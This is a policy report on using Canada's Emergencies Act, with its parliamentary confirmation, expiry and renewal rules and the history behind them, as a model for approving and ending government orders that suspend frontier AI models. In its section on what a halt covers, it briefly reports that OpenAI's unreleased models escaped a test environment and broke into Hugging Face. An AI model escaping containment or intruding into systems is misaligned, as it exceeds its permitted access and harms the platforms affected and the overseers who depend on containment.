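# Parliamentary confirmation and expiry of emergency powers as a model for suspending powerful AI systems

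## The question: who should approve an emergency halt to an AI model

Emergency powers are extra powers that a government takes for a limited time to deal with a danger its ordinary powers cannot meet. Many countries have laws that set who may take them, on what grounds and for how long. Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) lets the federal cabinet act at once, requires it to ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm what it has done, and ends the emergency on a fixed date unless the cabinet renews it. In 2026 the United States faced a similar problem when its government ordered a company to cut off access to two artificial intelligence (AI) models. No American statute specified who should approve such an order or when it should end.

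A few days after a company releases a model to the public, someone might show the government a way to make it produce working attack software. If the finding is right, each hour of delay gives attackers more time, and the government cannot wait for a legislature to assemble, hear evidence and vote. But the finding may be wrong or exaggerated, in which case an order to withdraw the model would take a tool away from a great many people for no benefit. Something close to this happened on 12 June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take two of them offline within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the finding and put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

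A power that works this fast is also easy to abuse. An official could use it to hurt a company the government dislikes or to favour a competitor. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the order arrived, so the order could look to the company like further punishment. Rozenshtein did not claim that it was. But if the official who orders a halt never has to justify it to anyone, outsiders cannot tell whether the motive was security or retaliation.

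Such a power may also last longer than the reason for it. *Permanent Emergency*, which looks at France and Israel, traces needlessly long emergencies to laws whose drafters assumed a return to normal and included nothing to force one. An order halting an AI model could likewise stay in force after the company had repaired the flaw, or after rival models had reached the same level of skill, because nobody was required to decide whether it should continue.

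### Act first, vote soon after, end on a date

Emergency law usually splits the decision between two bodies that act at different times. The executive (the ministers and departments that run the government) decides whether to start the measure, because it can act within hours and holds the intelligence reports. The legislature then has days to examine the reasons and decide whether the measure should continue. The power expires on a date fixed in advance, even if everyone has lost interest in it.

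*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* defines an emergency constitution as the rules on who can declare an emergency and under which conditions, who needs to approve the declaration, and who then gets which special powers. Horváth's *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* compared forty European constitutions on points like these and found that some have detailed rules and others almost none.

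A faulty lift can illustrate the terms. The manager of an apartment block hears a grinding noise in the lift. The house rules let the manager declare the lift unsafe and shut it immediately. This is a *declaration*, the formal act by which someone states that an emergency exists and so gains temporary extra powers. The closure is already in force, but the residents' committee must approve or reject it within a week in a *confirmation vote*. The closure ends automatically after thirty days, on its *expiry date* (lawyers also call this a sunset). If the spare part has not arrived by then, the manager may extend the closure for another thirty days. This is a *renewal*, called a continuation in the Canadian Act. If the engineer finds only a loose panel and the manager reopens the lift on the third day, that is a *revocation*, an end before the expiry date.

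The house rules also need a *lapse rule* in case the committee cannot find an evening to meet. A lapse rule settles whether a measure ends or continues when the people who should vote on it do not. Real laws differ on this. In Ireland, an emergency order stays in force unless both Houses of the legislature resolve within 21 days to annul it (Rooney 2020). In Michigan, a state of energy emergency lasts at most 90 days unless a majority in both chambers votes to extend it, according to the Mackinac Center, a research organisation in the state. Canada's Act falls between these. A declaration stays in force if Parliament has not yet voted, but only until its expiry date, when the cabinet must renew it or let it end.

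If an emergency measure lapses unless the legislature approves it, the government has to find a majority and give its reasons in public. If the measure stays in force until the legislature votes to end it, its opponents have to find the majority, and legislators who would rather not be on record can avoid voting. Renewal rules also vary: in Michigan only the legislature can extend an energy emergency, whereas other laws let the executive extend its own measure after reviewing the facts again. That kind of expiry date is of some use because it makes the executive reconsider, but it doesn't involve anyone else in the decision.

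### What a government halts when it halts a model

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that American lawmakers who want "kill switches" for AI haven't made clear who would activate them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. The second question requires some technical background.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so American bills use the amount of computing that went into training, the process by which a model learns from data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the oversight of such models, sets the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and later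 modifications. A machine performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. Another House bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses dollar thresholds instead. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology.

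Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most people who use a frontier model never have them. Instead, they use an app or their own software to send a request over the internet to servers that the company owns or rents, where the model computes an answer and returns it. A model offered this way is a *hosted* model, and its weights stay with the company.

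Switching off a hosted model is therefore quick. The company stops answering requests, and every user worldwide loses access at once. The company can also take narrower steps. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical means for several responses, including suspending risky accounts or uses, ending user access, and a full shutdown. Because the weights remain in place, the company can later restore the service. The government cannot switch the model off itself, so it must order the company to act and depend on the company's engineers to carry out the order.

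An emergency halt does not work once a company has published a model's weights. *Open weights* are model files that anyone may download and run, and neither the developer nor the government can switch off copies on other people's machines. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, concludes that a power to switch models off applies fully only to hosted models with closed weights, and that the useful time to intervene with open models is before publication. Open models also limit what an order against a hosted model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, if a government suspends a hosted model because of a dangerous capability, people may be able to download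 a model with the same capability within months. Maldonado would require officials to show, before restricting an American model, that open or foreign systems do not already offer the capability in question.

A company can also run a powerful model without offering it to anybody. *Deployment* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. (The FRONTIER Act's definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so giving it to outside testers would not count.) *Internal use* is the company's own use of a model, whether or not it has released it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes companies internally using versions without the usual safeguards, built to comply with any request. It also notes that an internal research system may be able to run code on the company's servers, which a public chatbot cannot. *AI Behind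 Closed Doors* (2025) discusses one valuable internal use, automating AI research.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An order limited to deployment could not have stopped the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after the disclosure, would cover only systems offered to third parties, while the FRONTIER Act would cover development, deployment and internal use.

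### Voting on a suspension and voting on a release

A *suspension order* is a government order that a company stop or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. Some who disliked the order of June 2026 still support the idea. Anthropic, the order's target, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein wants Congress to provide the standards and the procedure.

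There is less agreement on who should check the official who signs the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress define the power, a specialist agency apply it and the courts review the result. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would issue the order. The company could request a hearing and challenge a final order in court, and committees of Congress would receive a copy within three days. Neither proposal includes a vote by legislators on the order itself.

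The case for adding legislative confirmation rests on the limits of judicial review. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. An order might pass that test and still do the public more harm than good. Legislators can weigh the harm against the good, and voters can hold them to account for their decision. However, few legislators are equipped to judge a disputed technical finding, some of the evidence may be secret, and a majority may back its own government out of loyalty. Canada's experience is especially relevant to this last concern.

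A vote on a suspension order differs from a vote on whether a company may release a model, but people confuse the two. In law, the government's June order withdrew products already in use, since Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* nonetheless said that companies now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. That claim has some merit, because a company that fears a sudden withdrawal will be tempted to ask first.

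The two votes differ in whether companies can release a model before the legislature acts. With a suspension vote, release is the default. Companies release models when they choose, and the legislature gets involved only after the executive has stopped one, so every model would stay on the market if the legislature never met. With a release vote, companies need permission from legislators before a new model can leave the company, and without a meeting no new model would be released.

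The evidence would also differ, since legislators voting on a suspension would have a specific incident or flaw to consider, while those voting on a release would have test results and a forecast. Release votes would be needed for every new model, whereas suspension votes would, one hopes, be rare. A release vote would have the advantage of coming before a company published open weights, when a refusal can still do some good. But it would not cover internal use, because a company that never asks to release a model would never trigger the vote.

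Existing proposals for checks before release mostly leave the decision to an agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The Center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The deadline is also a lapse rule, and it favours the company when the agency does nothing. The bill summarised by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would reverse this default by stopping advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.

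Under another bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer could not deploy a "covered" model without complying with a federal evaluation programme. Congress would have to approve any change to the definition of "covered", but officials would make the decisions about individual models.

Most of what follows concerns the vote on a suspension order, because it more closely resembles the Canadian procedure. The report later compares it with the alternative, a vote on release.

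## What the McDonald Commission proposed and what Parliament enacted

The Canadian procedure replaced a law that had almost no checks of this kind. Parliament passed the War Measures Act in August 1914, in the first weeks of the First World War, after little more than half an hour of debate. The Act was barely two pages long, according to historyofrights.ca's *War Measures Act*. In 1981 the McDonald Commission, an inquiry into police wrongdoing, recommended ways for Parliament to control its use. In 1988 Parliament repealed the Act and replaced it with the *Emergencies Act*, which adopted only some of the Commission's recommendations.

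### Emergency government by proclamation

To use the War Measures Act, the federal cabinet proclaimed that "war, invasion, or insurrection, real or apprehended" existed. In law the proclamation was conclusive evidence of this, so nobody could argue in court that there was no insurrection. The cabinet could then make whatever regulations it thought necessary or advisable for the security, defence, peace, order and welfare of Canada. The Act listed censorship, arrest, deportation, control of trade and seizure of property as examples, but the cabinet could go beyond the list. Anyone who broke a regulation faced up to five years in prison.

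Canada had modelled its Act on a British law passed the same month, which set a maximum sentence of three months and expired soon after the war. The McDonald Commission's *Freedom and Security under the Law* (1981) found it unclear whether the Canadian Act was originally meant to be permanent, but thought it likely was.

Parliament had no formal part in this until 1960. An amendment that year required the cabinet to lay a proclamation before Parliament and let ten members force a debate on revoking it. The cabinet still did not need Parliament to vote its approval, and a proclamation still had no expiry date. If Parliament was not sitting, the cabinet could wait to lay the proclamation until Parliament next met, and the Act set no deadline for that meeting. The same amendment exempted emergency measures from the new Canadian Bill of Rights. Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, wanted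 the Act to forbid the cabinet from exiling citizens or taking away their citizenship, but the government refused. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker suggested that a parliamentary committee examine the Act later, but Parliament never set one up.

Governments used the Act in both world wars and were slow to give it up. The first period ran from August 1914 to January 1920, according to a Government of Canada research paper. The cabinet outlawed several organisations in that period, including the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical labour union, and made it an offence to attend their meetings. It also interned thousands of "enemy aliens". The second period began shortly before Canada declared war in September 1939 and ended in 1945, but later statutes kept some wartime orders in force until April 1951.

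The cabinet's treatment of Japanese Canadians in those years became the best-known abuse of the Act. It forced some 20,000 of them from their homes, and their property was then sold, as the MP David Orlikow reminded the House of Commons in 1987. On 15 December 1945, more than three months after Japan had surrendered, the cabinet used the Act to authorise the deportation of people "of the Japanese race". The orders also covered British subjects by birth, who then included people born in Canada, and anyone deported would lose their citizenship.

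### October 1970

The third use came in peacetime. On 5 October 1970, members of the Front de libération du Québec (FLQ), a small violent group that wanted independence for Quebec, kidnapped James Cross, the British trade commissioner in Montreal. Other members then kidnapped Pierre Laporte, a minister in the Quebec government, and later murdered him. Quebec and the city of Montreal asked the federal government for exceptional powers, and at 4 a.m. on 16 October the cabinet proclaimed an apprehended insurrection.

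The regulations that came with the proclamation made it a crime to belong to the FLQ. Police could search and arrest without a warrant and hold people for seven days without charge, and a provincial attorney general could extend this by up to fourteen days. The government published these rules at eleven that morning, seven hours after they took effect.

By the McDonald Commission's count, police arrested 467 people under the Act and prosecutors pursued cases against five. One reason for the low number of cases was that a senior Quebec justice official had told some prosecutors that the regulations were not retroactive, so they needed evidence that a suspect had belonged to or supported the FLQ on or after 16 October. Police had made many of the arrests within hours of the proclamation, which left suspects little time to do anything the new rules prohibited. The figures show how many people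 the police could detain without a case that would stand up in court, though they do not prove that the other 462 had no connection with the group. Police also used the powers outside Quebec. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Submissions to The Honorable Perrin Beatty* (1987) mentions raids on student and peace activists in Winnipeg and in Guelph, Ontario.

Although the Act required neither a vote of approval nor an expiry date, the government asked the House of Commons for a vote. On 19 October the House approved the proclamation by 190 votes to 16, on the understanding that it would end by 30 April 1971 unless the House extended it.

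Parliament did not test the government's evidence very hard before the vote. On 16 October the justice minister, John Turner, told the House that some of the information could not be made public. On 23 October, four days after the vote, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said that the decision had rested on facts the whole country knew. William Higgitt, head of the federal police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), later testified that nobody had asked the RCMP whether an insurrection was likely. Voting against the government was also unpopular. Orlikow, one of the few members who did, remembered that constituents had thought it was the wrong decision.

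In early November Higgitt advised ministers that the RCMP did not need the special powers to continue. The cabinet kept the proclamation in force until early December. Parliament then replaced it with a temporary statute that contained milder versions of the same rules and expired on 30 April 1971, almost six months after Higgitt's advice.

### How a police inquiry came to study emergency powers

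In 1970 the RCMP also ran Canada's domestic intelligence through its Security Service. After the crisis, ministers complained that the Service had known too little about the FLQ. It responded by gathering much more intelligence on groups that supported Quebec's independence, and some of its operations were illegal.

The emergency powers expired on schedule, but some of the officers who had used them carried on in this way, as though the emergency had not ended. One told the Commission that many of the emergency measures still seemed necessary to those doing the work. Another said they had expected a permanent law to follow and had continued as if it might arrive at any time.

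Some of these operations eventually led the federal government to appoint the Commission on 6 July 1977, the date given in its first report, *Security and Information* (1979). Justice David McDonald chaired it, and the other members were Donald Rickerd and Guy Gilbert. The government asked them to examine RCMP wrongdoing and to advise whether Canada's laws were adequate for protecting national security. The second task led the commissioners to study the War Measures Act. They did not consider it their job to decide whether the government had been right to use the Act in 1970, and they left natural disasters out of their study.

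### What the Commission recommended

The Commission wanted to keep the War Measures Act because war or insurrection might require the cabinet to act at once. But it wanted the Act to remain limited to war, invasion and insurrection. For lesser threats to security, it thought the cabinet should ask Parliament for a special law each time. The commissioners recognised that the government had no milder emergency power in 1970. They saw the attraction of creating one, but noted that many citizens objected in principle to giving the executive more power to act before Parliament had agreed.

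The McDonald Commission proposed that Parliament debate a proclamation immediately, or within seven days if it had to be recalled, and then approve or reject it. This would close the gap in the 1960 amendment, which had let a cabinet govern by proclamation until Parliament met. A proclamation would last at most twelve months, and Parliament could extend it by up to twelve months at a time. The Commission did not say whether a proclamation would lapse if Parliament met but failed to vote on it.

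A useful debate also required members to know why the government had acted. The Commission expected ministers to explain their reasons openly where they could. For secret material, it suggested that Parliament meet in closed session, as it had during the Second World War, that ministers brief the opposition leaders, or that a small committee from all recognised parties study the evidence and report its conclusions to the House.

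The Commission had already proposed such a committee to oversee the intelligence services. It acknowledged that opposition members who accepted secret briefings would be less free to criticise the government, and that some might leak what they learned for political advantage. The Commission saw "no tidy solution" to the first problem, but it still preferred informed members to an opposition that depended on leaks.

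The proclamation only allowed the cabinet to make regulations, so the regulations themselves needed separate treatment. Officials had drafted regulations on detention, censorship and other matters in 1962, but had apparently never submitted them to the cabinet for approval. The Commission wanted Parliament to debate and approve such drafts in calm times. Any further regulations the cabinet made during a crisis would lapse after 30 days unless Parliament approved them.

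The Commission also recommended protections for individuals. The cabinet would lose any power to exile citizens or revoke their citizenship, and ministers could no longer order detention without trial. Police would have to charge a suspect within seven days of arrest. A tribunal would compensate people whose rights the government had infringed without just cause, including those who had lost their liberty. Gilbert disagreed with parts of the chapter on emergencies and filed a minority report.

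### Bill C-77, proposal by proposal

Perrin Beatty, the minister of national defence, introduced Bill C-77 on 26 June 1987, almost six years after the Commission reported. A Commons committee and then the Senate amended the bill, and it became law on 21 July 1988. The table compares the Commission's main recommendations with the finished Act. A sitting day is a day on which a House of Parliament meets.

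| McDonald Commission, 1981 | *Emergencies Act*, 1988 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the War Measures Act and amend it | Repeals it | Rejected |
| Limit standing powers to war, invasion and insurrection, with special laws for lesser threats | Creates four standing categories of emergency | Rejected |
| Recall Parliament within seven days if necessary, and have it approve or reject the proclamation | Requires the same recall, and a confirmation motion in both Houses within seven sitting days | Adopted, with more time if Parliament is already sitting |
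| End a proclamation within twelve months unless Parliament extends it | Ends a declaration after 30 to 120 days, depending on the category; the cabinet can renew it and then seek confirmation | Altered |
| Tell Parliament the grounds, with a separate route for secrets | Requires reasons with the motion; sends unpublished orders to a committee that meets in private | Partly adopted |
| Have Parliament approve regulations in advance, and let any others lapse after 30 days without approval | Requires the cabinet to present regulations within two sitting days; they stand unless both Houses revoke them | Rejected |
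| List rights that no emergency law may override | Leaves the constitutional Charter of Rights in force | Altered |
| Create a tribunal to compensate people for lost property or liberty | Requires a minister to pay reasonable compensation, with an appeal to a judge | Altered |

The Act's time limits are much shorter than those the Commission proposed. A cabinet facing a repeat of October 1970 would have to renew its declaration after 30 days, whereas the Commission's proposal would have allowed a year.

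The Commission wanted emergency regulations to lapse within 30 days if Parliament did not vote on them, but under the Act they stay in force until the emergency ends unless both Houses vote to remove them. The Act also provides for less review of secret material than the Commission proposed. The committee can examine orders that the cabinet has kept unpublished, but the Act provides no similar way to examine secret evidence that an emergency exists, which was the Commission's main concern.

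### Four standing categories

Parliament departed most from the Commission's proposals by giving the cabinet standing powers for four kinds of emergency. A public welfare emergency covers natural disasters, disease, accidents and pollution. A public order emergency arises from threats to the security of Canada, and an international emergency from intimidation, coercion or violence involving other countries. The fourth kind is war. For the first three, the Act lists what the cabinet may do. In a public order emergency, for example, it can restrict travel and certain public assemblies, but the list does not include detention without charge.

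The Commission had not studied natural disasters, so Parliament did not overrule it by creating the public welfare category. The two disagreed about security threats that fall short of war or insurrection. Beatty, quoted by another MP in the Government of Canada's record of the debate, argued that the old Act did not allow a moderate response to a peacetime emergency. A cabinet that has only one very strong power may use it on a problem that needs much less. The Commission's answer was for Parliament to pass a narrow law when such a threat arose, because members would then know the danger and could fit the powers to it.

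Canada's history gives each side some support. In 1970 Parliament wrote a narrower law, but not until December, and the cabinet relied on the War Measures Act in the meantime. The 1914 Act shows that Parliament could legislate within days in a crisis, but also that it might take little care. The US Congress can similarly create a standing power to suspend AI models, or wait and legislate when a dangerous one appears.

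### What critics said and what changed

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sent its objections to Beatty in October 1987. It welcomed the end of the War Measures Act and accepted that some special powers might be necessary. But it found the bill's definitions vague and its safeguards weak, and it made 23 recommendations.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's first complaint was that the bill never properly defined an emergency. The bill defined a public welfare emergency as one caused by a flood or a storm, but didn't say how severe it had to be. The cabinet could also declare an emergency when one existed in its "opinion", and the Association feared that courts would then refuse to examine whether one did. It wanted judges to ask whether the government had reasonable grounds, without substituting their own judgment for the government's. It also wanted each proclamation to explain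 why Parliament could not have passed a special law in time, which would have brought the bill closer to the Commission's approach.

Other objections concerned particular powers. The bill let the cabinet ban public assemblies during a public order emergency, including protests against the declaration itself. The association also worried that ministers would use the bill to end inconvenient strikes. In the Commons, Orlikow's New Democratic Party drew heavily on the association's brief and announced it would oppose the bill as drafted.

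According to the Government of Canada's research paper, the legislative committee then accepted a definition of "national emergency" in the body of the Act, where the first version had only a description in the preamble. The cabinet now had to believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency existed, wording that Beatty suggested would let courts test the decision. It could restrict only assemblies that might reasonably be expected to lead to a breach of the peace. It could not use public welfare powers to end a strike or lockout, or international emergency powers for censorship. The Senate added a ban on using the war powers for conscription. The research paper attributes many of these changes to criticism in general, so it is hard to say how many the association brought about.

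Some of the association's main demands failed. It had asked for a rule that the government use the least intrusive measures likely to work, with courts able to strike down more intrusive ones. It had also wanted public order emergencies to be defined without relying on the broad definition of security threats in the law governing Canada's intelligence service. Parliament kept the link to that definition, and it did not list the specific powers the government could use in a war emergency.

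Observers also disagreed about the confirmation vote. Some considered parliamentary control one of the Act's strengths and far more extensive than under the old law. Others called it illusory, because a government with a majority could almost always extend an emergency for as long as it wanted. The lopsided vote of October 1970 gives the sceptics some support, although members then had no statutory right to a statement of reasons.

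### How much the Commission shaped the Act

Alford (2023) writes that Parliament passed the *Emergencies Act* in response to the abuses of 1970 and the RCMP's unlawful activities in the following decade, which the Commission had documented. This links the Act to the problems the Commission exposed, but it does not show that the drafters worked from its recommendations. The seven-day recall and the votes on renewal resemble the Commission's ideas, but Beatty's criticism of the old Act, as quoted in the Commons, rested on experience with it and did not mention the Commission. The Commission's influence is clearer in the Act's definition of threats to Canada's security. The Commission recommended that a statute for the security intelligence agency define these threats. Parliament passed such a statute in 1984, and the *Emergencies Act* borrows its definition.

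Other parts of the design came from earlier sources. The government drafted a civil emergencies law in the spring of 1971, six years before the Commission existed, but never introduced it. The right of a small group of members to force a debate on revocation goes back to the 1960 amendment. Under a 1920 British law, emergency regulations expired after seven days unless both Houses continued them.

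The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms became part of the constitution in 1982, after the Commission had reported. Courts could now strike down laws that violated it, and it already guaranteed some of what the Commission had asked for, including the right of citizens to remain in Canada. Unlike the 1960 amendment, which had excluded the Bill of Rights, the bill did not try to exclude the Charter.

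The treatment of Japanese Canadians came up repeatedly in the debates, partly because survivors were still waiting for compensation after 45 years. Orlikow used their case to argue that the government should be required to compensate people, since the bill seemed only to allow it. The final Act includes that requirement. It also bars the cabinet from using its emergency powers to intern citizens or permanent residents because of their race or national origin. The events of 1970 also seem to have weighed heavily on Beatty. Unpublished's *After the Freedom Convoy, What Is the Emergencies Act Actually For?* quotes the former minister calling them "the most egregious violation of civil liberties in my lifetime".

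## How a declaration is confirmed, revoked, renewed and ended

The federal cabinet can declare an emergency only if the situation meets the definition of a *national emergency* in section 3 of Canada's *Emergencies Act*. The situation must be urgent, critical and temporary, and it must be one that no other law of Canada can deal with effectively. It must also either seriously endanger the lives, health or safety of Canadians and exceed a province's capacity or authority to deal with it, or seriously threaten the federal government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

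The last condition is meant to stop a cabinet from using emergency powers merely because they are quicker than the ordinary law. The courts determine how strictly it applies. In *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), a Federal Court of Appeal case about the Act's only use, the government argued that judges should defer to the cabinet even on what the conditions mean. The three judges disagreed. They held that the cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency once the conditions exist, but much less over whether they exist, because that is an objective question.

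The judges did not expect ministers to work through every statute in the middle of a crisis, because that would turn the Act into a "straitjacket". But the cabinet must show why the obvious alternatives, such as existing criminal offences, would not be enough. This reading may not last, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments are due as late as May 2027, and the Court has not set a hearing date.

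### Four categories and their expiry dates

The situation must also fit one of the Act's four categories. The category determines what the cabinet may order, which provinces it must consult and how long the declaration lasts.

| Category | Expires after | Examples of what the cabinet may order | Provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | 90 days | Evacuate an area, requisition property, control the distribution of essential goods | Consult those affected |
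| Public order | 30 days | Restrict travel and some assemblies, secure protected places, take over utilities | Consult those affected |
| International | 60 days | Control an industry, take property, remove some non-citizens from Canada | Consult all, as far as practicable |
| War | 120 days | Anything it reasonably believes necessary or advisable, except conscription | Consult all, as far as practicable |

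The category that lets the cabinet restrict protest has the shortest period. War has the longest, even though it gives the cabinet the broadest powers, so Parliament cannot have set the periods by the strength of the powers alone. It may have considered how long each kind of danger usually lasts.

A public order emergency must also arise from a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the law on the country's intelligence service. The definition covers espionage and sabotage, covert or threatening foreign influence, serious violence for political, religious or ideological ends, and attempts to overthrow the government by violence. It excludes lawful protest unless the protest accompanies one of these activities. The Federal Court of Appeal interpreted serious violence against people to mean bodily harm. The official inquiry into the events of 2022 recommended that the Act stop using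 this definition, but in its 2024 response the Government of Canada said it would consider the court rulings before deciding whether to amend the Act.

A province can sometimes block a declaration. If a public order emergency affects only one province, the cabinet cannot declare it until that province's government has indicated that the problem exceeds its capacity or authority. The same rule applies to a public welfare emergency that is mainly in one province. Without this rule, a federal cabinet could use a local flood or riot to take over work that belongs to a province. When a public order emergency affects several provinces and consulting them first would cause a harmful delay, the cabinet can consult them after the declaration but before asking Parliament to confirm it.

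Except in war, the declaration must describe the emergency and list the measures the cabinet expects to need. A welfare or public order declaration must also name the area affected if it is less than the whole country, and the cabinet's orders then apply only there. The Act prevents the cabinet from using an emergency order to change the Act itself, so ministers cannot order a later expiry date or cancel the vote.

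### The confirmation vote

A declaration takes effect on the day the cabinet issues it. Under section 58, a minister must then table (formally present) a signed motion for confirmation in each House within seven sitting days. The motion must come with an explanation of the cabinet's reasons and a report on its consultations with the provinces. Each House counts its own sitting days, so the deadline can fall on different dates in the Commons and the Senate.

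The explanation forces ministers to commit to a set of reasons early on. The Federal Court of Appeal treated it as the cabinet's reasons for declaring the emergency. When government lawyers later offered justifications that appeared neither there nor in the memorandum advising the prime minister, the judges refused to rely on them. A cabinet that tells Parliament little therefore has fewer reasons it can use in its defence if someone sues.

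If either House is adjourned or Parliament is between sessions when the cabinet declares an emergency, the members must return within seven days, and the minister must introduce the motion on the first day they sit. This prevents a cabinet from using the summer break to govern by decree until autumn. During an election campaign there is no House of Commons to recall, so the Act sets no fixed deadline and requires Parliament to meet "at the earliest opportunity".

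Each House takes up the motion on the sitting day after the minister tables it and debates it without interruption, which keeps the government from pushing it aside for other business. The phrase "without interruption" is not entirely clear, and in 2022 one MP asked the Speaker to rule on what it required, according to the debates published on openparliament.ca.

A vote against the declaration in either House revokes it that day, and the other House need not vote. The government therefore needs a majority in both. In principle the Senate, whose members are appointed, can end an emergency that the elected Commons supports.

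Section 58 has no deadline for the vote, however. The Speaker calls it when the House is "ready for the question". In practice, according to Courthouse Libraries BC, this happens when the list of speakers runs out or the government imposes closure, which cuts off debate. If the debate drags on or a minister tables the motion late, the declaration and its orders stay in force until the expiry date under the Act's lapse rule. A government that fears losing the vote therefore has a reason to let its supporters prolong the debate.

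### How members can force a vote

If debate is slow, twenty members of the Commons or ten senators can force a vote under section 59 by signing a motion to revoke the declaration. Their House must take up the motion within three sitting days and may debate it for at most ten hours, after which the Speaker must call the vote. If the motion passes, the declaration ends on the date the motion specifies, which can be the day of the vote. Under the Act, the agreement of one House is enough, although a 2001 research paper published by the Government of Canada describes revocation as needing both.

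Members can also bring a section 59 motion after a confirmation vote. A member who supported a declaration in its first week may change their mind by the third if the danger has passed or the police have misused their powers. In a welfare or public order emergency, the motion can end the declaration in one part of the country and leave it in force elsewhere.

A fairly small opposition party can gather enough signatures to force a debate, but it needs a majority to revoke the declaration. If the governing party controls both Houses and its members stay loyal, a revocation motion does little more than make them vote in public.

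### Published and secret orders

The cabinet restricts people's lives through the orders and regulations it makes under a declaration. Section 61 requires ministers to lay each one before both Houses within two sitting days, so that members can compare what the cabinet is doing with what it said it would do.

Twenty MPs or ten senators can propose cancelling or amending an order. Their House must begin debating the proposal within three sitting days, and the debate has no ten-hour limit. If that House agrees, it asks the other House to concur, and the other House must begin its own debate within three sitting days. The order is cancelled or amended only if both Houses agree.

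It is thus harder to remove one bad order than to end the whole emergency. Suppose most MPs accept that a declaration is justified but object to an order freezing bank accounts. If the Senate supports the order, the Commons can only accept it or revoke the entire declaration. Threatening revocation may persuade the cabinet to withdraw or change the order, but MPs who believe the danger is real will hesitate to make that threat.

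If an order is too sensitive to publish, the cabinet must send it to a joint committee of both Houses. Section 62 also makes this committee responsible for reviewing the government's use of emergency powers in general. The committee's members and staff must take an oath of secrecy, according to HillNotes' *The Emergencies Act* (2022), a guide from the Library of Parliament. Every party with at least twelve MPs has a seat, as do the leaders of the main groups in the Senate or their nominees. The government therefore cannot keep a secret order from the opposition once the committee exists.

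The committee considers unpublished orders in private. Within thirty days of receiving one, it can revoke or amend the order by its own vote, which neither House can do alone. A smaller group has to decide because a full debate in Parliament would reveal the order's contents.

The weak point is that the Act does not say when Parliament must create the committee, and until the committee exists the cabinet has nobody to send an unpublished order to. In 2022 the two Houses did not give the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency its instructions until March, after the emergency had ended. In its 2024 response, the government accepted that Parliament should set up any future committee as soon as possible. The committee must report at least every sixty days, which is twice the term of a public order emergency. It must also report within three sitting days of a revocation motion,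 in time for the debate, and within seven sitting days of a renewal or of the emergency's end.

### Renewal and the end of an emergency

The cabinet can renew a declaration before it expires if it believes on reasonable grounds that the emergency will continue. Each renewal can last as long as the original period, which is up to thirty days for a public order emergency. The Act does not limit the number of renewals.

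Before renewing, ministers must review every order still in force and cancel or amend any that are no longer necessary. They then have seven sitting days to ask both Houses for confirmation under section 60. The motion must name the orders the cabinet wants to keep, and the minister must table a report on the review along with the reasons for renewing. These requirements are meant to catch measures that made sense in the first days but that nobody has reconsidered since.

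Parliament has more control over individual orders at this point. Either House can delete an order from the list, and that order ends when the House adopts the amended motion. In the earlier example, the Commons could now end the order freezing bank accounts without the Senate's agreement and still let the emergency continue.

If either House rejects the renewal altogether before the original expiry date, the vote cancels only the extension, and the declaration still expires on that date. If the vote comes after that date, the declaration and all its orders end on the day of the vote.

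The cabinet can also revoke a declaration at any time without asking Parliament. When an emergency ends, for whatever reason, every order made under it ends on the same day. Parliament could keep the orders in force by passing a new law, as it did after the Second World War, but the cabinet could not do so alone.

### Compensation and the inquiry

Under Part V of the Act, a minister must award reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss, injury or damage because of something done under the emergency powers. Claimants do not have to prove that the measure was unlawful. If the government requisitions a farmer's trucks during a flood, the farmer can claim compensation even if everyone agrees that the government needed them. Without this rule, a few people would bear the losses from measures that protect everyone else, and ministers would have less reason to consider those losses.

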